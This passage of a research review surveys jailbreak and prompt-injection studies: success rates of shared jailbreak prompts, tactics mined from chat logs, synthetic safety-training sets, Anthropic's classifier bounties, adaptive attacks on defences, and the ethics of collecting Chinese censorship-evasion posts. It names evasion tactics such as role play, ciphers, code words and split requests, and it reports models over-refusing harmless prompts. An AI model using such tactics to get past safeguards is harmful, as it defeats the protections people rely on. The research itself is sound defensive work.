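|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is high because the forbidden subjects included legal advice and political lobbying, which the models usually helped with anyway. On illegal activity, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the plain questions and 51.7% of those with a jailbreak. On political lobbying, jailbreaks lowered the answer rate from 96.7% to 89.6%, partly because the model sometimes stayed in its assigned character and declined requests outside that role.

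Five of the prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Less popular prompts could be just as effective. Of 129 prompts sampled from the smaller groups, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5.

Some prompts may also reach public collections late or not at all. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to share prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The missing prompts may include some that users hid because they worked well, whereas the posts missing from Weibo collections are mainly those that the platform blocked.

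### Mining tactics from ordinary chats

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, looked for tactics in two public sets of chatbot logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Nobody had asked these users to attack the model. A log also records requests that the model refused, which a collection of surviving posts can't do. The method, called WildTeaming, has five steps:

1. The researchers selected single-message conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged the request or the answer. They kept about 16,850 requests that also drew a harmful answer from Tulu 2 7B, a small model with light safety training.
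2. They read about 200 of these requests and defined 35 tactics.
3. GPT-4 reduced each request to its plain meaning and listed the tactics around it, adding new ones where necessary. It found 105,438 instances.
4. A program grouped instances whose definitions were similar, which left 5,688 clusters.
5. To create an attack, another language model rewrote a plain harmful request using a random selection of tactics. Two filters then removed rewrites that had changed the subject or lost the harmful intent.

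The first step dropped every request that failed against Tulu, which lost one advantage of using logs. The number of clusters is also somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one tactic.

Jiang and colleagues describe users' requests as the richest source of tactics, but the samples they compared differed greatly in size. They found 5,688 clusters of tactics in 16,854 user requests and 162 in 400 prompts from PAIR, a program in which a language model keeps revising an attack after it fails. That is 0.34 clusters per user request and 0.41 per PAIR prompt. Tactics start to repeat as a sample grows, which lowers the users' figure, so a proper comparison would need samples of equal size.

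### More variety at a similar success rate

The researchers tested WildTeaming on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They compared it with PAIR and with AutoDAN, which repeatedly alters jailbreaks that people have written. They left a third method, GCG, out of the comparison of variety because it was too slow. GCG searches for strings of characters that make the model more likely to agree, and the results are usually gibberish.

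They measured variety by how often a method found several different successful attacks on the same request within 30 tries. If *S*(*i*) is the share of requests for which it found at least *i*, then

variety score = [*S*(1) + *S*(2) + *S*(3) + *S*(4) + *S*(5)] ÷ 5.

A method that always finds one successful attack but never a second scores 20%.

| Target | Method | Success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|---|
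| Vicuna 7B | WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | WildTeaming | 92.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 88.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4 | WildTeaming | 79.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 78.6% | 44.9% |

WildTeaming and PAIR succeeded about equally often, but WildTeaming succeeded in more ways. Jiang and colleagues report that it found up to 4.6 times as many different successful attacks as other methods. Its variety score was only 1.1 to 1.5 times that of PAIR, the strongest rival, across the six models tested, but about 4.4 to 4.5 times AutoDAN's on the four open models where AutoDAN could run.

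The comparison between WildTeaming and PAIR is some of the best evidence that real users' tactics help a red team, because both methods used the same language model to write their attacks. The filters don't explain the difference either, since WildTeaming scored 83.4% without them in a smaller test on Vicuna, against 56.1% for PAIR. But PAIR keeps refining earlier attempts, while WildTeaming draws new tactics each time, which would produce variety wherever the tactics came from. The study doesn't include a version that draws at random from a list of tactics invented by a model. A human starting point also isn't enough, since AutoDAN began with human-written jailbreaks and produced near copies of them.

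### Training on 262,000 synthetic examples

Jiang and colleagues then used the mined tactics to create WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with model answers for safety training. It has four parts:

| Type of prompt | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Rewritten as a jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

The set is synthetic. GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts, GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote them with two to seven mined tactics each, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. Only the tactics come from real users, just as only the spellings did in ANTHRO's attacks. The harmless plain prompts sound dangerous, and the harmless jailbreaks use the same tactics to ask for something acceptable.

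The researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, plus different kinds of safety data. Lower figures are better in every column of the table. The DAN column uses jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | DAN prompts that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreaks refused |
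|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful parts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| WildJailbreak, plain parts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak, jailbreak parts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The full set greatly improved safety with little over-refusal. The model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless jailbreaks, apparently because it had learned to refuse the style itself. That would be a nuisance for ordinary users, since Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks closely resembled regular prompts for games and stories in which ChatGPT plays a character. A collection of attacks doesn't supply the harmless counterparts that prevent this over-refusal.

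Training on the synthetic attacks also helped against real ones, reducing the success rate of DAN prompts from 66.0% to 14.0%. But WildJailbreak's own test attacks succeeded only 1.7% of the time, so testing only on prompts from the same generator would have made the model look much safer than it was. The two tests used different harmful requests, which may explain part of the gap. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* acknowledges that its prompts don't fully resemble those of real users and may carry the style of the models that wrote them.

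The older public data included Shen and colleagues' prompts, yet the model trained on it did worse on the DAN test than the one trained on WildJailbreak. This is weak evidence that synthetic prompts are better for training, because most of the older data came from datasets built to record which of two answers people preferred. Jiang and colleagues suspect that many of the preferred answers were still poor examples to imitate.

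### Mostly role play, few altered spellings

The mined tactics overlap only slightly with those of censored users. Inventing a scenario accounted for 15.5% of the mined tactics, giving the model a personality for 8.8%, ordering it to comply for 8.2%, and supplying the beginning of the answer for 8.0%. Replacing sensitive words with pseudonyms or coded terms accounted for 4.3%, and softening the wording for 4.2%. Altered spelling was not among the 15 most common tactics, even though the least common of these accounted for only 1.7%.

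The percentages are better read as a ranking than as exact shares. The 15 tactics add up to 77%, but an appendix describes the 20 largest clusters as a small fraction of all tactics. The percentages are also shares of tactics, not prompts. Since the average prompt contained about six tactics, coded terms could appear in as many as a quarter of the prompts.

The selection probably undercounts altered spellings. An example was included only if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the request or the answer, and the service missed most of the respelled requests in Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment. Tulu, a small model, then had to give a harmful answer, so the data would also leave out requests whose spelling it couldn't interpret.

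A red-teaming exercise that did not use these filters found a similar pattern. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva 7B, a small Italian model, and labelled the tactics in 1,364 conversations. Role play and fictional or innocent-sounding framing appeared in 51.0% of them. Encoding and obfuscation, which included paraphrases and rare languages as well as altered spellings, appeared in 10.2%. This category had the lowest success rate of the seven, at 9.4%, compared with 15.1% for role play and framing. A stronger model might have understood more of the disguised requests.

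One reason for the difference is that a word list can't follow instructions, so asking it to play a character is pointless. A chatbot usually recognises a plainly worded request but can be persuaded to answer it, so users try to overcome the refusal. In Wei and colleagues' terms, most of these tactics exploit the conflict between following instructions and being safe, while respelling exploits gaps in safety training.

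The clearest overlap is in coded terms and humour. Jiang and colleagues found users hiding harmful requests in jokes, which resembles the satire on Weibo. The coded terms work differently, because a jailbreaker can explain the code to the model in the same message, but on social media that explanation would reveal the code to the moderator. A harmless example in WildJailbreak includes an instruction to call left-handed people "southpaws" and discrimination "handedness bias".

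Expert attackers seem to use disguise more. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, hid the text with ciphers. However, the researchers chose the set for its range rather than to show how often people use each method.

### Two million conversations

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) asked whether jailbreaks are more sophisticated than ordinary chats. They combined 2.2 million conversations from six datasets, including the two that Jiang and colleagues mined and two from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They sampled about 104,000 of these and compared them on measures such as length, vocabulary, readability and predictability.

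Jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than ordinary conversations, with a negligible difference in 33 of 36 comparisons. The largest difference was in length, but a randomly chosen successful jailbreak would still be longer than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation only about 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues conclude that the limits of human ingenuity restrict how sophisticated jailbreaks become, and that defenders don't face an endless arms race with everyday users.

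Their definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion and makes the study better evidence about openly toxic chats than about evasion. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side had an automatic toxicity score above 0.5, and as a success if the model's side did too. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return therefore counts as a successful jailbreaker, while someone who politely obtains dangerous instructions through a story does not. Respelling can also lower a toxicity score, as Le and colleagues showed with Perspective API, so heavily disguised requests would tend to be counted as ordinary conversations.

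Users' messages in WildChat stayed about as toxic over time, but the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly remained so. Creo and colleagues attribute the change in the answers to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those updates may have done little to stop shared jailbreaks, since Shen and colleagues found the June version of GPT-3.5 almost as vulnerable as the March version.

### How mined prompts age

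The JailbreakHub prompts lost most of their power between June and November 2023. Shen and colleagues ran the same test on three versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version | Question alone | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, the model was less likely to answer a forbidden question with one of these jailbreaks attached than without one. It even refused harmless questions such as 1 + 1 when the researchers attached old jailbreaks to them. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak prompts themselves. Aswal and Jaiswal similarly found that adding well-known jailbreak instructions made their respelled requests less effective.

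Small changes to spelling or wording made the old prompts work more often, though their average success rate stayed well below its earlier level. Jailbreakers can therefore use altered spelling to hide a familiar exploit, even when they leave the harmful request in plain words. Three less popular prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version without any changes, and two of those came from Discord.

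Old jailbreak prompts seem to stay useful longer as training data than as attacks. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and only 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own classifications, without new human labels, cut the share missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts.

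These figures may understate how quickly jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues drew many of their examples from JailbreakChat, a website that had stopped adding prompts after May 2023, according to Shen and colleagues. Piet's team also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. A detector that learns from its own verdicts can't learn from attacks it misses, so the team added a second method. It attaches the suspicious wording to questions known to be harmful and checks whether the model now answers them. This method missed more jailbreaks overall, at 4.1%, but caught some machine-generated attacks unlike anything in the training data.

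Some old prompts still worked in 2025. Students in Giarrusso and colleagues' study used DAN prompts in 22 conversations with Minerva and succeeded in seven (32%), compared with 14% of all conversations. The sample is very small, and results from Minerva are weak evidence of how a leading model would respond. None of these studies tested the 2023 prompts on a flagship model from 2026.

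## Safeguards trained on generated attacks and tested by people

WildJailbreak took its tactics from chatbot users but used language models to write its prompts. Anthropic also used generated text to train its constitutional classifiers, which screen both requests and answers. These classifiers are the strongest case for synthetic data, because hundreds of people then spent thousands of hours trying to get past them and mostly failed.

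### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. For example, the rules on chemical weapons block requests to acquire restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

A language model without safety training then wrote requests covering the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs translated these examples, reworded them, or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. The researchers also had a model generate complete attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. Some of the ideas therefore came from people, but nobody had to collect texts that people had written.

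By generating data, a company can train classifiers without waiting for enough people to ask how to make chemical weapons, and it can produce a new training set whenever it changes a rule. The classifiers generally caught more attacks when they trained on more examples and more kinds of alteration. But many of the generated attacks drew answers that had little to do with the original question, and training on those examples made the classifiers worse.

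The training also covered disguised text. The output classifier checks only the answer, so a user could evade it by teaching the model a code for its answers, as DeepSeek's users did with number spellings. The input classifier's instructions therefore treat any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language as harmful, whatever the message. Taken literally, this rule would also stop a novelist from explaining an invented language to the model.

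### Harmless examples and over-refusal

A classifier gives each text a score, and its developers set the threshold at which it blocks the text. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent questions. If training on harmless examples lowers the scores of innocent questions, the developers can use a lower threshold without blocking too many of them. Adding generated examples of allowed content improved the robustness of Sharma and colleagues' classifiers by more than 40%.

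These examples covered ordinary chemistry, unrelated subjects such as gardening, and harmful requests outside chemistry, which these classifiers were supposed to ignore. Leaving out any of the three groups made the results worse.

The first version was still far too strict and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A later version used smaller classifiers and more rules describing harmless content. It cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% on machine-generated jailbreaks, including types of alteration not used in training. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The later version required 23.7% more computation.

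Chemists would notice the classifiers more than other users would. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but only 1.5% of those in an easier set.

### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the strict prototype, meaning one approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400.

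None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. Many of the best reports relied on weaknesses in the automatic grading. Some came from rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, and others from getting very long answers that scored points because of their length. The prototype's resistance is weak evidence about a usable product, because it also refused nearly half of ordinary traffic.

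Anthropic then opened a version of Claude with safeguards to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least the first question and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four entrants cleared all eight questions, none before the sixth day, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. In the automated tests, no single alteration had worked on every question.

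The most successful strategies included ciphers, role play, and replacing the name of a dangerous chemical with a harmless word such as "water". Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because entrants learned immediately from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, and because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

### Reading the answer together with the question

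In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, much as Gong and colleagues had done with pictures. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. A classifier that saw only the answer could not recognise the code words.

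The team therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It used more compute, so they added a first step that screens all traffic with a classifier that uses less. In the final system, the first check uses Claude's internal activity while it writes, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

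| System | Attempts by red teamers | Serious weaknesses | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much compute as running the model. The gain in robustness is less certain, because at the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none.

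Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. In the newer comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that drop did not come from the new design.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty program found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

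Evading the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Answers may not always get worse, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* concludes that jailbroken frontier models keep their capabilities.

### What single-message tests missed

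Some other defences held up much worse against people. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers attacked four models based on Llama 3 8B, each trained with a different defence. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes and could send as many messages as they liked. The six automated attacks used only one message.

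| Defence | ASR, people | ASR, best automated attack | ASR, all six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The study reports that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. That description fits LAT and CYGNET best. People succeeded well under 70% of the time against RR, and automated attacks also did well against DERTA. The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers, whose setup may have differed from the study's.

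People could also send several messages, which the automated attacks couldn't, and about 92% of their successes took more than one. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as a direct comparison between people and machines, and add that the human attacks cost orders of magnitude more.

RR tended to produce gibberish when certain terms came up. The red teamers got around this by substituting other words or giving the forbidden things new names, a tactic that would be familiar to Weibo users. Although the defence was part of the model itself, it had some of the weaknesses of a keyword filter.

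### Fixed, adaptive and human attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

Much of the study concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The table compares one fixed attack template with an automated search that could revise its attack up to 800 times.

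| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard (a guard classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini looked perfectly safe on the fixed test even without a defence. PIGuard made the adaptive attacks succeed less often, but it also stopped the agents from completing many legitimate tasks.

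RR is a form of a defence called circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model that beat circuit breakers 100% of the time on requests from the same benchmark, whereas the six older programs in the 2024 results had together managed 8.3%. The older programs' failure therefore reflected their own limits more than a general limit of automated attacks. Unlike people at a chat window, however, the newer attacker could see how likely the target model was to produce a harmful answer.

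More than 500 people entered a prompt-injection contest for the study. At least one person succeeded against each of the 29 combinations of model and defence, while the automated search succeeded against 69% of them. The people had an advantage because many of them attacked each combination, whereas the search ran only once. Only three people tried all 29 combinations, and two of them did worse than the search. The third succeeded against 75%, which is fairly close to the search's rate, though people put different amounts of effort into different combinations.

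### Who wrote the attack, whether it adapts, and what it is for

Comparisons of "human" and "automated" attacks often mix up three separate questions: whether a person or a machine wrote the attack, whether the attacker could revise it after failing, and whether developers used it to train a safeguard or to test one.

| Attacks | Writer | Fixed or adaptive | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples generated from Anthropic's rules | Machine | Fixed | Training |
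| Anthropic's public challenge | People | Adaptive | Testing |
| Saved conversations from red teamers | People | Fixed | Testing |
| Nasr and colleagues' automated search | Machine | Adaptive | Testing |
| *EvoHarmBench* | Machine, from users' posts | Adaptive | Testing |
| Dinan and colleagues' evasive messages | People | Adaptive | Both |

Cunningham and colleagues tested a check on Claude's internal activity by replaying about 7,000 saved exchanges from red teamers, and only about 1.4% succeeded. This shows how the check handles known human attacks, but the attacks were fixed, so the people who wrote them could not adapt them to the check.

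The same caution applies to repairs. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response* reports that Amazon researchers jailbroke Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in 2026. Anthropic said that an updated classifier blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases, but an attacker who revised the exploit might succeed much more often.

Synthetic examples can be good for training a classifier even if people are better at finding the attacks it still misses. But synthetic training doesn't guarantee a robust safeguard. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained on generated prompt injections, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test and 96% of the time under Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search.

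Anthropic's results don't establish that synthetic examples are better than collected ones, because neither paper trained a comparable classifier on collected attacks. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful red-team attacks, but what it learned didn't reliably carry over to other settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. That preliminary experiment trained the model itself, so it is weak evidence about a guard classifier.

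The later classifiers may also have been trained on some human attacks. Cunningham and colleagues limited their 7,000 test exchanges to red teamers whose work they had never used for training, which implies that they had trained on the work of other red teamers.

### Have automated attackers caught up?

By 2026, automated attackers had beaten people on some tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that learned to attack other models by playing against them. The researchers removed the human-written attacks from a set of prompt-injection tasks and had GPT-Red write new ones. Its average attack success rate was substantially higher than the human red teamers'. In a footnote, they caution that this doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in general. The human attacks also came from an existing dataset, so their writers apparently had no chance to revise them for this comparison.

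*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, a 2025 study of 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches also succeeded more often than manual ones (69.5% versus 47.6%). The participants may have differed in skill as well as method, since someone who can automate an attack may also be a better attacker.

Automated attacks have also succeeded against strong safeguards. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a fully automated method whose only feedback is whether the safeguard blocked each attempt. The institute believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. People designed the method, so the result is better evidence that a machine can search for attacks than that people are no longer needed.

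Copies of published attacks did much worse. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) recreated several published attacks as fixed templates, and none of 40 attempts worked on the leading models it tested. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. The templates did not adapt, so the original methods might have done better.

The strongest safeguards are better measured by how long an expert takes to break them than by whether an attack exists. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every leading model it tested, but the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. A safeguard that takes hours to break would stop many casual users, though perhaps not a well-funded group.

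### Hired attackers and ordinary evaders

People paid to attack a safeguard are not representative of the people who evade filters in daily life. Li and colleagues' red teamers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and most had already tested at least three leading models. Anthropic chose its bounty participants from 800 applicants, partly for their experience.

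Incentives also shape what participants write. Nasr and colleagues' contest deducted points for every token, so it rewarded very short attacks regardless of how people would naturally write them. Anthropic's bounty rewarded detailed answers to a fixed list of questions, which encouraged participants to exploit the grading.

None of these attackers had to keep a disguised message understandable to other people, as Weibo users do. A paid red teamer can try hundreds of unreadable prompts and keep the one that works. Their successes are good evidence of what a safeguard can withstand, but not of how often a platform's users will choose homophones over split characters or code words.

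## Who is exposed when evasion data is collected

People who disguise posts on Weibo or RedNote have not agreed to have them studied, unlike Anthropic's paid red teamers, who knew that the company would study their attacks. Some of them are trying to avoid censors, who could use a collection of their posts. Examples of indirect wording labelled with its meaning are useful for both fraud detection and political censorship.

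### A leaked dataset for monitoring public opinion

In March 2025, journalists described a leaked Chinese dataset for sorting articles and posts with a language model. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it in an unsecured database on a Baidu server. It contained 133,000 items totaling 300 GB, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025). Its latest entries were from December 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*.

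Each article comes with the same instruction, which China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) translates. The model must act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put the article into one of 38 categories. The highest-priority categories are military affairs, social developments and current political affairs. When China Media Project gave the instruction to Baidu's ordinary chatbot, Ernie Bot, it returned a category in a machine-readable format, so sorting posts this way doesn't require a purpose-built censorship model.

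The instructions also cover indirect criticism. TechCrunch reports that they single out political satire, including historical analogies about current political figures. One item is an anecdote about the loss of power that uses the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". It contains no altered spelling, so correcting the text wouldn't reveal the criticism. Weibo users had rated satire highly as a tactic, and someone has evidently tried to automate its detection.

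It is not known how well the system worked. China Media Project found that articles about officials sentenced for corruption were split between two categories. It is also unclear how much coded speech the dataset contains, because China Media Project analysed only a small part of it and TechCrunch described ten examples, most of them plainly worded news reports and complaints.

Nothing in the data identifies its owner. TechCrunch cautions that storage on a Baidu server doesn't mean Baidu was involved. China Media Project couldn't confirm that Baidu was the source, although it treats the dataset as Baidu's in parts of its article.

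The dataset's stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring", which in China is both a government function and an industry. State media, private companies and universities track online opinion for paying clients, and in 2013 local governments made up 57% of those clients. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told TechCrunch that the dataset was clear evidence that the government or its affiliates wanted to use language models for repression. That is plausible, but a monitoring company might report a post to a client instead of deleting it. A report to the local government could be worse for the post's author than a deletion.

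Labelled examples like these can also train another model. A developer could train a fraud detector in the same way, using different categories.

### A campaign against irregular language

On 11 October 2024, China's internet regulator and its education ministry announced a campaign to standardise online language. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the notice. The targets include distorting the sound, form or meaning of words, inventing online jargon, and overusing obscure expressions. This description covers homophones, altered characters and slang. The campaign focused on prominent places such as trending lists and home pages. Its official aim, also reported in Jiang's (2024) *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online*, was a healthier online environment for minors.

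PEN International's *China* interpreted the notice as a crackdown on the puns and codewords that people use to get around censorship. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* focused more on young people's slang and abbreviations. The notice is broad enough to cover both. According to China Digital Times, many Chinese commenters blamed the censors and large platforms for the coded language. People often did adopt these spellings because a filter had blocked the normal ones.

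A revised national language law took effect on 1 January 2026. It adds requirements for wording in cyberspace and a chapter on legal liability, according to Wei's *人大常委会丨每年9月第三周为国家通用语言文字推广普及宣传周* (2025). Online publications, including games, must use standard Chinese as their basic form of expression, according to the government website gov.cn. NPC Observer's *China Amends Common Language Law to Expand Mandarin Use* places the law within a wider effort to promote Mandarin among all ethnic groups, so it isn't simply a continuation of the 2024 campaign.

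Chinese officials have continued to pay attention to disguised wording. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Beijing's authorities told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material. Weibo, RedNote and other platforms also expanded their databases of known violations. The campaign mainly targeted fake, violent and vulgar AI-generated content, but platforms could use the same improvements against political posts.

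### What a censor would gain from research data

Chinese platforms already have far more banned material than any researcher. Zhuang Rongwen, a senior propaganda official, wrote that campaigns in the same series removed 828 million items and penalised 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025 (translated by Cowhig, 2026). These figures cover all "illegal and undesirable information", so they don't show how much was political or disguised. Still, the 5,002 posts in *EvoHarmBench* would add very little to what the platforms already have.

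In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator, argues that censors lack the right data because repression leads people to censor themselves or write in code, which leaves models fewer clear examples of dissent to learn from. Posts from X or Facebook are only partly useful because people write differently there, and foreign workers often can't decode Chinese slang. Law advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the government can't harvest their coded posts as training data.

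If Law is right, the explanations in a research dataset are more sensitive than the posts. *EvoHarmBench* includes notes that explain what each post means and how it is disguised. Similar notes on political posts would give censors the information they lack.

A government could also buy those notes cheaply. Jian and colleagues paid their annotators about 2.45 yuan per post. At that rate, having two people label all 5,002 posts would cost roughly 24,500 yuan, or about US$3,500. Published notes would therefore save a large censor little money, unless they covered a closed community whose language the censor's staff didn't know.

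General-purpose chatbots can help with monitoring too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. Withholding a single dataset can protect the people whose posts are in it, even though it won't stop a determined government from monitoring people in other ways.

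### Consent through the terms of service

Jian and colleagues argue that they didn't need individual consent because users had accepted terms that allow platforms to use posts for safety research and better moderation. They add that asking each writer wasn't feasible. At most, this shows the research was permitted. Someone who disguises a political joke to keep it from a platform's moderators has not really agreed to help improve the moderation.

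If researchers needed consent for every post, people who promote fraudulent gambling sites could veto research that protects their victims. Consent matters more when the writer of the post is the main person at risk.

The team also anonymised the posts by masking names, phone numbers, email addresses, account names and web addresses with a program, and by removing times, places and post numbers. People then checked a random 10% of the posts, or about 500. Even if they found no identifying details, up to about 0.6% of the whole set, or 30 posts, could still contain some (at 95% confidence).

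Jian and colleagues say that nobody can identify the writers from the text alone, and that search engines can't find the posts because the platforms have removed them. But other users read the posts before reporting them and may have kept copies, and the platforms may have kept the originals. Anonymisation therefore protects writers from strangers better than from the platform, or from an authority that can demand its records. Unusual wordplay makes a post easier to match to a saved copy, which is a more serious concern for a dissident than for a spammer who sends the same advert thousands of times.

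The work also exposes annotators to upsetting material. Jian and colleagues' five annotators read about 100 offensive or fraudulent posts a day. The team warned them beforehand and let them withdraw at any time.

### Tactics that are already public

Zhou and colleagues defend *CSSBench* by arguing that people already use its disguises widely, so documenting them mainly helps defenders. This is convincing for pinyin, homophones and inserted symbols, which anyone who reads Chinese can produce. The researchers also didn't expose anyone evading censorship, because they didn't collect anyone's posts.

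The argument is weaker for slang. A community's code words may appear in public posts, but few outsiders understand them, and a glossary removes that protection. The argument is also weaker for complete attacks than for descriptions of tactics. The *CSSBench* paper prints whole disguised requests with English translations, and it links to a public copy of the dataset, although its ethics section encourages users to restrict access for non-experts.

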